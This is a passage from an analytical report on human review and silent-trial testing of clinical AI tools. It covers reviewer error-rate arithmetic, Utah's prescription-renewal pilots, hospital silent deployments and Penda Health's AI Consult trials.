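Out of all outputs, a share *e* starts out wrong. The reviewer fixes a share *c* of these, which leaves *e*(1 − *c*). The remaining outputs, 1 − *e*, start out right, and the reviewer makes a share *s* of them wrong. The error rate after review is therefore:

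*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer catches 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, review brings the error rate down to 2.95%:

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295

If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 1.39%:

0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0139

The reviewer is just as good in the second case, but there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *e* is above *s*/(*s* + *c*). For this reviewer, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 1.6%.

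The table also includes a weaker reviewer who catches only a third of errors, roughly the rate in the message experiment. The 1% rate for spoiled outputs is again an assumption.

| AI error rate | After review, 60% of errors caught | After review, one third caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39% | 1.66% |
| 5% | 2.95% | 4.28% |
| 20% | 8.80% | 14.13% |

For the weaker reviewer, the break-even point rises to 2.9%. At an AI error rate of 5%, this reviewer prevents, on balance, less than one error per 100 outputs read.

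Nobody has good measurements of *s* in ordinary care, and a small change in *s* matters a lot when the AI is accurate. If the reviewer who catches 60% of errors spoiled only one correct output in 1,000, the break-even point would fall below 0.2%, and review would be worthwhile for almost any tool now in use. The g-AMIE experiment suggests that *s* can be well above zero when reviewers rewrite diagnoses freely, but *s* is probably much lower when they can only approve a draft or send it back.

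The formula also treats all errors as equal. At an AI error rate of 1%, the reviewer in the first example fixes six errors per 1,000 outputs and adds about ten. Review still reduces total harm if the errors it removes are, on average, more than 1.65 times as harmful as those it adds, as they would be if the six were dangerous drug doses and the ten were clumsy sentences.

A reviewer's catch rate, *c*, can also change, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for particular objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If clinical reviewers do the same, *c* will fall as the AI improves, and loss of skill would lower it further. A hospital that measured its reviewers'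 catch rate in the first month of a new tool could not assume it would be the same two years later.

### Withdrawing review in stages

If review stops being worthwhile once a tool is accurate enough, it makes sense to start with full review and reduce it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) that lets an AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient answers questions online and pays $4. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

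The plan has three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review renewals soon afterwards. In phase three, the AI renews prescriptions by itself and physicians check a random sample. Sources disagree on the details of the first two phases. Healthesystems says phase one covers the first 250 patients, while Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes it as the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. For phase two, Healthesystems says physicians review all of the next 1,000 cases, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample.

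Doctronic has withdrawn physician review more slowly than it hoped. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the start, according to Fierce Healthcare, physicians were still reviewing everything under phase one. Nonalgorithmic's November account reports no move to phase two and gives a total of 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600.

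The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was in place, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every decision. That defence depends on how well the physicians catch errors, and it no longer applies once the pilot reaches phase two.

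Doctronic reports that in the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Because only disagreements got a second review, that review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. To get an unbiased figure, the company would have to send some of the approved renewals to a second physician as well.

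The AI also declined to renew in 28% of cases and referred them to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save physicians work, but the phase one results would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. It does not give the number of renewals reviewed, but even if physicians had reviewed all 2,317 requests, the 13 would be more than one in 200. A status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents. It rates the disagreements reported by then from "no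 risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

Utah has since approved pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires its rate of agreement with physicians to exceed 98% over the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescription goes out, and 99% over the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

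Fixed thresholds are better than a general promise of "consistent safety", but agreement between a physician and an AI is a poor measure of whether the AI is right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of requests and the physicians, like those in the message experiment, notice a third of the errors. They would object to about 1.7% of requests and agree with 98.3%, which is enough to pass the first threshold. Less attentive physicians would agree more often, so automation bias makes the AI look ready for less supervision. Even with perfect reviewers, 250 requests is a small sample. The threshold allows four disagreements, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.6%.

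Physicians also can't catch an error if they lack the information needed to spot it. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no evidence in the public materials that the system can access a patient's laboratory results or physician's notes. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. If a patient's last test was abnormal and the AI doesn't have the result, the reviewing physician may not have it either and would then agree with the AI's decision.

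Random sampling in the last phase would be better at finding common problems than rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals and physicians checked 10% of them, they would see one such mistake in every 10,000 renewals on average. If they noticed only a third of the mistakes they saw, they would catch one in every 30,000 renewals. By then, about 30 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

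Utah could learn much more from phase one by mixing in some renewal requests from fictional patients, each known to be wrong, and counting how many the physicians reject. This would measure *c* directly, and the state could then use the agreement rate to estimate the number of real errors. With only 20 physicians and four planted errors, Biro and colleagues found that approval was very weak evidence of correctness in their setting.

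### What helps reviewers

A popular suggestion is for clinicians to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who first recorded a provisional reading were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Writing down one's own judgement first therefore seems to raise both *c* and *s*, which helps when the tool is often wrong but does harm when it is nearly always right.

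*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians gave their own assessment either before or after seeing the AI's. In both groups, the AI then wrote a comparison of where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scores were higher than the 75% that clinicians achieved with conventional resources. The comparison may have helped more than the order, although the trial did not test it separately. The AI alone scored 90%, so the clinicians mostly saw good advice. The trial cannot show which order is safer when the advice is bad, which is when going first should matter most.

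Explanations have helped clinicians catch a model's mistakes less than many designers hoped. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians also saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the 11.3-point fall without explanations. Many of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not take this as the warning it should have been. The 20 hours of training in the Pakistani trial did not prevent automation bias either, though it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

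When an AI keeps working on a case after a mistake, how the reviewer corrects it also matters. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases, mostly from hospital records, to several AI systems one step at a time, and tried different ways of continuing each case after the AI's first important mistake. The AI fixed 24.8% of the mistakes when it was only told to reconsider, and 73.6% when the correction gave the problem, the right action and the reason.

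After a fuller correction, the AI made a new and potentially unsafe decision within the next two steps in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. A reviewer who corrects the AI and then leaves may therefore miss a new danger. The practical answer is to check again after a correction, though this takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. These replays involved no patients, and the ratings concern potential harm, so the rates in real care could be quite different.

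A review of only the final diagnosis can miss potentially harmful decisions the AI made earlier. In the same study, 55.2% of the cases from a Chinese hospital in which the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm, often because the AI had left out something urgent. When an AI advises on a hospital patient's tests and treatment day by day, the review therefore has to happen at the points where decisions take effect.

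Other improvements are plausible but less well tested. The g-AMIE reviewers asked for ways to contact the patient, and shorter notes would leave them more time to think. Since they were good at checking facts against the transcript, a tool could link each statement in its draft to the source to make it quick to verify. For a drug renewal, this would mean showing the latest blood test with its date, or stating that there is none.

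### Review as accountability

Defenders of review can argue that it also makes somebody answerable for the patient's care, which the formula leaves out because it treats review only as a filter for errors. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE so that a licensed physician keeps responsibility for each diagnosis and plan, whatever effect the edits have. Jaiswal and colleagues make a related point about Utah. When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can turn to a named clinician, a licensing board and an insurer. Responsibility for an automated renewal is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

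There are good reasons to keep a physician responsible even where review no longer reduces the number of errors. A patient may want to know why they received a drug, and a physician can explain the decision, apologize and change the treatment. Review also reveals disagreements between physicians and the AI, which the developer and the regulator can investigate.

A clinic could make one physician accountable for the service without having them approve every output. That physician would have the authority to switch the service off and would spend the time on difficult cases and planted-error tests instead of hundreds of routine approvals. Ben Green warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that a duty to review can give false comfort and shift the blame for a faulty system onto the people who review its outputs. A physician with 20 seconds per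 renewal and no access to the blood tests is in that position. Blaming them for an error they had no means of finding would be unfair, whether or not the law would hold them liable.

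## What can a hospital learn by running a model silently?

How much human review a tool needs depends on how often it is wrong. A hospital can't just rely on the developer's error rate, because the same model may do worse with other patients, other scanners or another record system. A silent trial lets the hospital count the model's errors on its own live data before any of them affects a patient's care.

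### The steps of a silent trial

The team first freezes the model by fixing the software version, the settings and the warning threshold, because results that mix two versions don't show how either one performs.

Connecting the model to live data often causes the most trouble. *DEPLOYR* reports on 12 models at Stanford Health Care that predicted whether a blood test would come back abnormal. Researchers had trained them on a research database, a processed copy of the medical record. The live record holds the same facts in a different form, so the team had to match them item by item. Some items in a research database are also not yet available when the model makes its prediction. For example, a diagnosis may carry the date of admission even though someone entered it a week later.

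The team then chooses what triggers a prediction and stops the prediction from being displayed. At Stanford, the models ran in the background whenever a clinician signed an order for the test. In Amsterdam, a model described in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* runs every morning and estimates each cardiology outpatient's risk of death or an unplanned hospital stay within two years. Its scores go into the medical record in a silent mode for research, so whether they stay hidden depends on who can open that part of the record.

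Each stored prediction needs a time stamp. Without one, the hospital can't tell whether a sepsis warning came before or after the doctor ordered antibiotics.

Later, the team has to find out what happened to the patient independently of the prediction. Stanford's software could fetch the laboratory result. Where the right answer is a matter of judgement, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests a consensus of several experts or an additional laboratory test. Those experts should not see the model's answer, since it might sway them.

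Finally, the team compares predictions with outcomes and decides whether to revise the model, drop it or go on to a study in which clinicians see the outputs. A common measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

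All 12 Stanford models had a lower AUC on live data than on stored data. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium (0.80 to 0.79) to 0.08 for sodium (0.79 to 0.71). The smallest drops could be due to chance, but all 12 would rarely fall by chance, even allowing for the patients that many of the models shared. The Stanford team recommends that hospitals use results from the silent trial when making the final decision to deploy a model. Cloud computing for the team's five-week trial cost less than $300, but the main expense is the staff who build and maintain the connections.

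### Why showing the output spoils the measurement

Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate under ordinary care. A model flags 80 of them, along with 120 patients who would stay well. If staff never see the alerts, researchers measure a sensitivity of 80% and find that 80 of the 200 alerts (40%) are correct.

Now suppose staff see the alerts and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations. The record then shows only 60 deteriorations, and the model flagged 40 of them. The 40 patients the staff rescued look like false alarms.

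| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who stay well | 120 | 160 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that look right | 40% | 20% |

The model is the same in both columns. In general, if its true sensitivity is *s* and staff prevent a share *h* of the deteriorations it flags, the measured sensitivity is:

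*s*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *sh*)

With *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.5, the measured sensitivity is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If staff prevented every flagged deterioration, it would be zero, even though the warning system was very useful.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model whose warnings help staff rescue patients as a "victim of its own success". Retraining the model on those patients' records may teach it that they were at low risk, and the next version could fail to warn when it should.

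Showing an output can also make a model look better than it is. If a ward sees a prediction of a long stay, it may delay planning the patient's discharge, and the patient stays longer as a result.

### The kidney model that failed in Toronto

A model built to predict which infant kidneys would need surgery did well on stored images, with an AUC of 0.90. In its first silent trial in the clinic, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, it flagged every kidney and its AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

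Kwong and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the model's poor performance in the silent trial. The infants were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. The team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUC only to 0.51. Blanking out one of these two inputs brought it to 0.57 at best.

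Then they looked at the image files. The training images were JPEGs, a format that discards some detail, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs and ran the same model on them, the AUC rose to between 0.84 and 0.85. In their summary, Kwong and colleagues attribute the recovery to corrections for age, side and file format together, but according to their own figures, nearly all of it came from correcting the file format.

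A silent trial can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, comment that comparing the two populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. Checking the file types certainly would have, but comparing the children's ages would have led the team to investigate the wrong cause.

The team had tried several fixes on the same data and kept the one that worked, so the recovered AUC was not an independent result. They therefore retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidney scans from 202 children. The AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model also used age and side.

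Most of the model's warnings would have been wrong. With age and side included, it had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. Since 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney, it must have flagged about 73 of those and about 293 others, so only about one warning in five was right. The team had chosen the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. Because the model caught more than that, a higher threshold might have reduced the false alarms without missing too many obstructed kidneys. A false alarm that leads only to a repeat ultrasound is harmless, but some of the other tests involve radiation, a needle and a urinary catheter.

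The number of scans also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from 28 children, because the team counted repeat scans separately. They checked the model's performance by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and reported a sensitivity above 90% in every group where they could calculate it. The figure for girls was 100%, but it was based on six scans. Even if those six were independent, a model that misses up to 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls could plausibly have got them all right.

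### From a children's heart unit to pathology laboratories

The performance of the length-of-stay model at Great Ormond Street Hospital fell less sharply. The model sorted children into short stays of one to three days and longer ones. It was right for 88% of patients in the stored test data and for about 78% of the 1,052 admissions in the silent deployment. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the live results as "consistent with the test set evaluations", despite the drop of about ten percentage points.

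A change in the mix of patients explains little of the drop in accuracy. About 73% of the stays in the test data were long, and the published figures imply roughly 63% in the silent period. If the model had stayed as good as before at recognizing long and short stays, that shift would have lowered its accuracy by only about one point, but it got worse at recognizing both.

The researchers do not investigate why, but the timing of the diagnoses may be the reason. When they prepared the training data, they assumed that the first diagnosis codes were known before admission, and assigned them to day one. If staff entered some of those codes later, the model would have learned from information that is not available on day one in live use. The hospital could test this by comparing the codes available at each live prediction with those in the finished record.

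The model could still be useful for planning beds, since always guessing "long" would have been right only about 63% of the time. But a manager who expected one error in eight cases would have found about one in four.

A silent trial also tests the systems around a model. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology, where laboratories scan tissue slides into very large image files. They first used it for EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. This task suits a silent trial because a molecular test can show whether the prediction was right.

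STEP searches the laboratory's system for new cases at set intervals and submits each slide to the model. Successive searches overlap to catch late arrivals, and the software recognizes slides it has already submitted to that version of the model. If a run fails, STEP records the failure and lets the team try again. If more information arrives later, STEP can attach it to the prediction.

Recording failures matters because a trial that counts only completed predictions will overstate a tool's usefulness. If a model is right on 90% of the slides it processes but fails to process 20 out of every 100, the laboratory gets only 72 right answers per 100 slides.

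Campanella and colleagues installed STEP at Mount Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Technical University of Munich, and had to change only the connections to each site's data and computers. They give no figures for failed runs, turnaround or EAGLE's accuracy at the three sites, so the paper is evidence that hospitals can share the software for a silent trial but provides no evidence on whether EAGLE is ready for patients.

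*P-WIN deployment* does report such problems. It describes a model that ran silently for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit, predicting critical deterioration. Requests for patient data sometimes failed, and only 4% of the alerts were right, although this was significantly better than the warning tool the researchers compared it with. A nurse would have had to check about 25 alerts to find one child in danger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much warning an alert gives, but the hospital now knows the number before asking any nurse to check the alerts.

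### When the record gives the wrong answer

Hiding the output stops the model from influencing the recorded outcome, but ordinary care still influences it, because clinicians prevent deteriorations without AI. In the example of the 200 alerts, suppose 30 of the 120 apparent false alarms concerned patients whom the staff had noticed and treated in time. The model was then right to warn about 110 patients, and 55% of its alerts were correct rather than 40%.

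In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (2022), Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues designed a silent trial with this problem in mind for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. They had trained their model to predict cardiac arrest but wanted to know whether it detected deterioration more generally, which the medical record does not label. In their six-month protocol, medical trainees therefore judge the risk at the bedside. The trainees work in the unit but are not responsible for the patients while taking part.

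A trainee scans a code at the bed and enters a risk estimate before seeing the model's. The screen then shows the model's recent predictions as a curve, and the trainee can drag the last point to a level that seems more sensible and record the reason. With about 200 admissions a month, the trial could cover up to 1,200 children.

The first estimate is better for measuring accuracy because the model can't have influenced it. The change between the two estimates shows how much the model influences its readers. But a trainee's judgement is an imperfect standard, because the trainee would mark the model as wrong if it detected a deterioration before any human could. The arrangement also makes it harder to keep the model silent, since a trainee who sees an alarming curve for a sick child may have to tell someone.

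In other cases, the patient record doesn't show whether the model was right about the patients for whom it matters most. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. A hospital could silently run such a model on everyone who has an ECG, but it could check the results only for patients whose doctors also ordered the scan.

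Leaving out the patients who weren't scanned would mean testing the model only on people whom doctors already suspected of having heart disease. If the hospital instead counted the unscanned patients as healthy, it would record some correct warnings as false alarms. Either way, it would learn little about the undiagnosed patients the model was meant to find. It could test the model fairly on them by offering the scan to a random sample of the unscanned patients, but the trial would then affect care.

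Recorded outcomes can also reflect the habits of the people who made the decisions. In the Toronto kidney study, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and the guidelines of the time. The model may therefore have learned partly how Toronto surgeons decide. If those surgeons were slower to operate on some group of children, a model that copied the delay would be scored as correct.

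### What researchers measure, and what CANAIRI wants them to measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* looked for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met its criteria. Campanella and colleagues note that these came from 16 countries and that, to their knowledge, EAGLE was the only model among them that reads ordinary stained pathology slides.

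Most of the 75 articles reported technical measures such as AUC, sensitivity and predictive value. Far fewer described how the researchers had checked outputs against what was clinically true in that setting, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. This is a serious gap because an AUC calculated against a poor record of outcomes is poor evidence. The articles also said relatively little about how people would work with the tool or whether anyone had consulted patients and staff.

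Kwong and colleagues show that asking people can take little effort. They gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits and received 44 replies. Thirty-four families said their top priority was knowing whether their child would need surgery, which suggests that the model was at least predicting the right outcome. About two thirds supported the use of AI in their child's care, while some of the others worried that it would replace their conversations with the doctor. The team used the answers to decide what to explain to families.

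The 75 published trials probably give too favourable a picture of how models perform, because a hospital that drops a model after a month of poor results has little reason to write an article about it. Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*.

McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational AI Trials, an international group that wants hospitals to test AI tools locally before using them. She argues in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) that a silent trial lets a hospital try a tool on its own system and data without large-scale disruption to its work. McCradden and colleagues add that the hospital can use the trial to choose a warning threshold, check whether the tool works equally well for different groups and see how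 it would fit into the daily routine. CANAIRI prefers the name "translational trial" for this broader test, which also covers law, cost and environmental effects.

The Toronto case strongly supports local testing. Two sets of images from the same hospital differed enough to make a model useless, and a different hospital may differ in many more ways. The argument for adding every item on CANAIRI's list is weaker, because a small hospital that must also assess the environmental effects of a bed-planning tool may decide not to test it at all. Such a hospital would do better to start with the data connection, the error rate and the number of alerts per shift.

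Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (February 2026) reported that no formal guidelines existed for silent trials and that CANAIRI was developing them. The group has been surveying experts to reach a consensus. Health AI Partnership's undated event notice, *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, advertises "emerging findings" from that survey and describes a toolkit for hospitals as work in progress.

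McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory. Without an agreed standard, however, a mandate might produce many trials that do the bare minimum and give no details of how the model performed in the clinic. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, complains about such trials in the same announcement. Requiring the results to be published, including the failures, would be a better start than only requiring a trial.

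### What only a visible output can show

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would use a model well. They might ignore a correct alert because the last ten were false, or follow a wrong one. *High Time for Pathology AI* also warns that silent deployment can't directly show that a tool reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. A tool that answers in two seconds may still slow a pathologist down if the answer takes ten minutes to check.

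In a separate pilot with 25 intensive care patients, Great Ormond Street showed clinicians a predicted length of stay and the records of three similar past patients. Clinicians rated the usefulness of those records at 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. The researchers argue that a middling score is desirable, because a very high one would mean that the tool was telling clinicians what they already knew. That is hard to accept, since clinicians would presumably also give a high score to a similar case that taught them something important. The pilot used a different model from the one in the main silent results, so its accuracy can't be assumed to be 78%.

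A silent trial also cannot show that patients would benefit. Joshi and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge an AI by its effect on patients, meaning the difference between what happens to them with it and what would have happened without it. The AI does not affect care during a silent trial, so there is no difference to measure.

Running a model silently can show the maximum number of patients it could have helped. The team compares the time of each correct warning with the time staff began treatment, and counts the warnings that came first. Suppose the model was right in 80 cases, and staff had already begun treatment in 50 of them. At most 30 patients could have gained from earlier treatment, and probably fewer, since some warnings would have come too late to help and staff would have ignored others. If the maximum is close to zero, the hospital can drop the model without paying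 for a trial.

### When to end the silence

Before starting a silent run, a team should decide how many outcomes it needs, what performance would be good enough and when it will stop. Otherwise it can always find a reason to collect another month of data, or stop on the day the results happen to look best.

When a hospital estimates a model's sensitivity, the number of patients with the condition matters more than the total number. If the true sensitivity is about 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is ±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*), where *n* is the number of patients with the condition. A margin of ten percentage points requires about 61 such patients, so if 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital has to run the model on around 3,000 people. Halving the margin to five points requires four times as many patients.

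A large hospital may collect data on 3,000 patients in weeks, but a short trial can miss the winter, when the patients and the pressure on staff are different. *P-WIN deployment* lists this as a limitation of its 90-day trial. The Amsterdam model predicts events over two years, so its researchers must wait that long after storing a prediction to score it fully. Joshi and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome that is closely related to the one of interest. For the Amsterdam model, this might be unplanned admissions within three months, though a model that predicts those well may be worse at predicting deaths a year later.

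Bad results can end a trial much sooner. The Toronto team's model flagged each of the first 50 kidneys, which was enough to show that it was broken without 523 scans. After a repair, the team has to test the revised model on new patients.

A silent run should also end when the results are good. Once the model has met the standard set for it, more months of silent running make the estimate of its performance only slightly more precise, and clinicians still don't see its correct warnings. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a small pilot next, in which clinicians see the outputs and researchers record whether clinicians understand them and why they override them. The step after that is a study that compares patients' outcomes with those of a group treated at the same time without the tool. The hospital should also suspend the tool if the data it needs are missing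 or its performance falls outside limits fixed in advance.

Checking those limits becomes difficult once clinicians can see the alerts, because every deterioration they prevent makes the model look less accurate. *DEPLOYR* therefore lets a hospital randomly show outputs for some patients and withhold them for others. The withheld outputs, like those Penda logged in shadow mode, let researchers estimate how accurate the model still is while in use.

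## Is it fair to hide outputs from the comparison group of a trial?

A silent trial treats all patients alike, but in a trial with a comparison group, an AI influences the care of some patients and not others, who may be at the same clinic. Penda Health ran two such studies in 2025. In the first, it generated warnings about the comparison group's patients but hid them. In the second, it switched the tool off for that group.

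### What Penda learned from hidden alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave half of its clinical officers in Nairobi access to AI Consult, choosing them at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to 57 officers with access and 18,990 visits to 49 officers for whom the tool ran in shadow mode. (The two groups add up to 39,579 visits, although the paper's headline figure is 39,849.)

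AI Consult checks a visit several times, as the officer records the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. If the officer fixes the problem behind a red alert, the next check will probably come back yellow or green. Penda called a visit "left in red" if the last check in any category was still red.

At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended this way. Penda then made the tool faster, told officers how their rates compared with their colleagues', and had peers coach them every week. The rate fell to 20% among officers with access and stayed at about 40% among the others.

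Officers with access also seemed to be learning. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

A visit that ends in green isn't necessarily better, because the same model raises the alert and decides whether to withdraw it. An officer may be able to clear a red by writing a fuller note. As an independent measure, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. From March, when the coaching began, officers with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The physicians found a treatment error in roughly 49% of visits with access and 57% of visits without it.

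These results favour the tool, but they are less solid than the size of the study suggests. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and chose the raters. Only officers with access to the tool received the coaching, so it may account for part of the gain. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, which could easily be chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered when Penda phoned them eight days after their visit. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could also be chance.

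From March, about 40% of the comparison group's 11,217 visits, or roughly 4,500, ended with a hidden red alert. If the group's officers had seen the alerts and done as well as their colleagues eventually did, about half of those visits would not have ended in red. Many of the problems were probably minor. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended in green.

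Penda's staff filed five safety reports about patients in the comparison group. In three of these cases, the officer might have avoided the lapse by seeing and following a red alert that was hidden. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. AI Consult had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

Coincidence is a poor explanation for these red alerts, because they were about what went wrong. Hindsight can still exaggerate their importance, since about 40% of the group's visits ended in red, and two in any five would be expected to have a red alert anyway. Access to the alerts did not guarantee safety either. An infant in the AI group died after red alerts about low oxygen, which the officer may never have seen because the display was unreliable in the first weeks.

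### The trial that switched the tool off

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients in a randomized trial at Penda's 16 clinics. They assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They disabled the tool for the second group, so nobody knows which of those patients would have had a red alert.

Disabling the tool was no fairer to the control patients than running it in shadow mode, because their officers would have seen no alerts either way. It spared the researchers the awkward position of holding warnings that nobody was reading, but they also learned less from each control patient.

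The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with AI.

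After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two arms were spread unevenly across the clinics. In the first study, Penda balanced its groups within each clinic, but the trial randomized officers with no reported balancing by clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm but only 9% of those in the control arm, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI arm and 13% of the control arm. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI patients were concentrated, the AI arm would look worse for reasons unrelated to the tool.

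Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 96 failures in 4,000 (2.4%) | 60 in 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 failures in 1,000 (1.2%) | 45 in 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both | 108 failures in 5,000 (2.2%) | 105 in 5,000 (2.1%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but it appears slightly harmful overall because most patients in the AI group went to the clinic where failures were more common.

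The estimates for 14 of the 16 real clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence. The article doesn't give failure rates by clinic. Differences between officers could also have contributed, since the average officer had only about two treatment failures and a few busy officers could shift the raw totals.

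The adjusted figure is better because it mostly compares officers working in the same clinic, but it is still not evidence of a benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that the decrease was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that this is an adjusted estimate and that the AI arm had eight more failures.

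### Good alerts that officers often ignored

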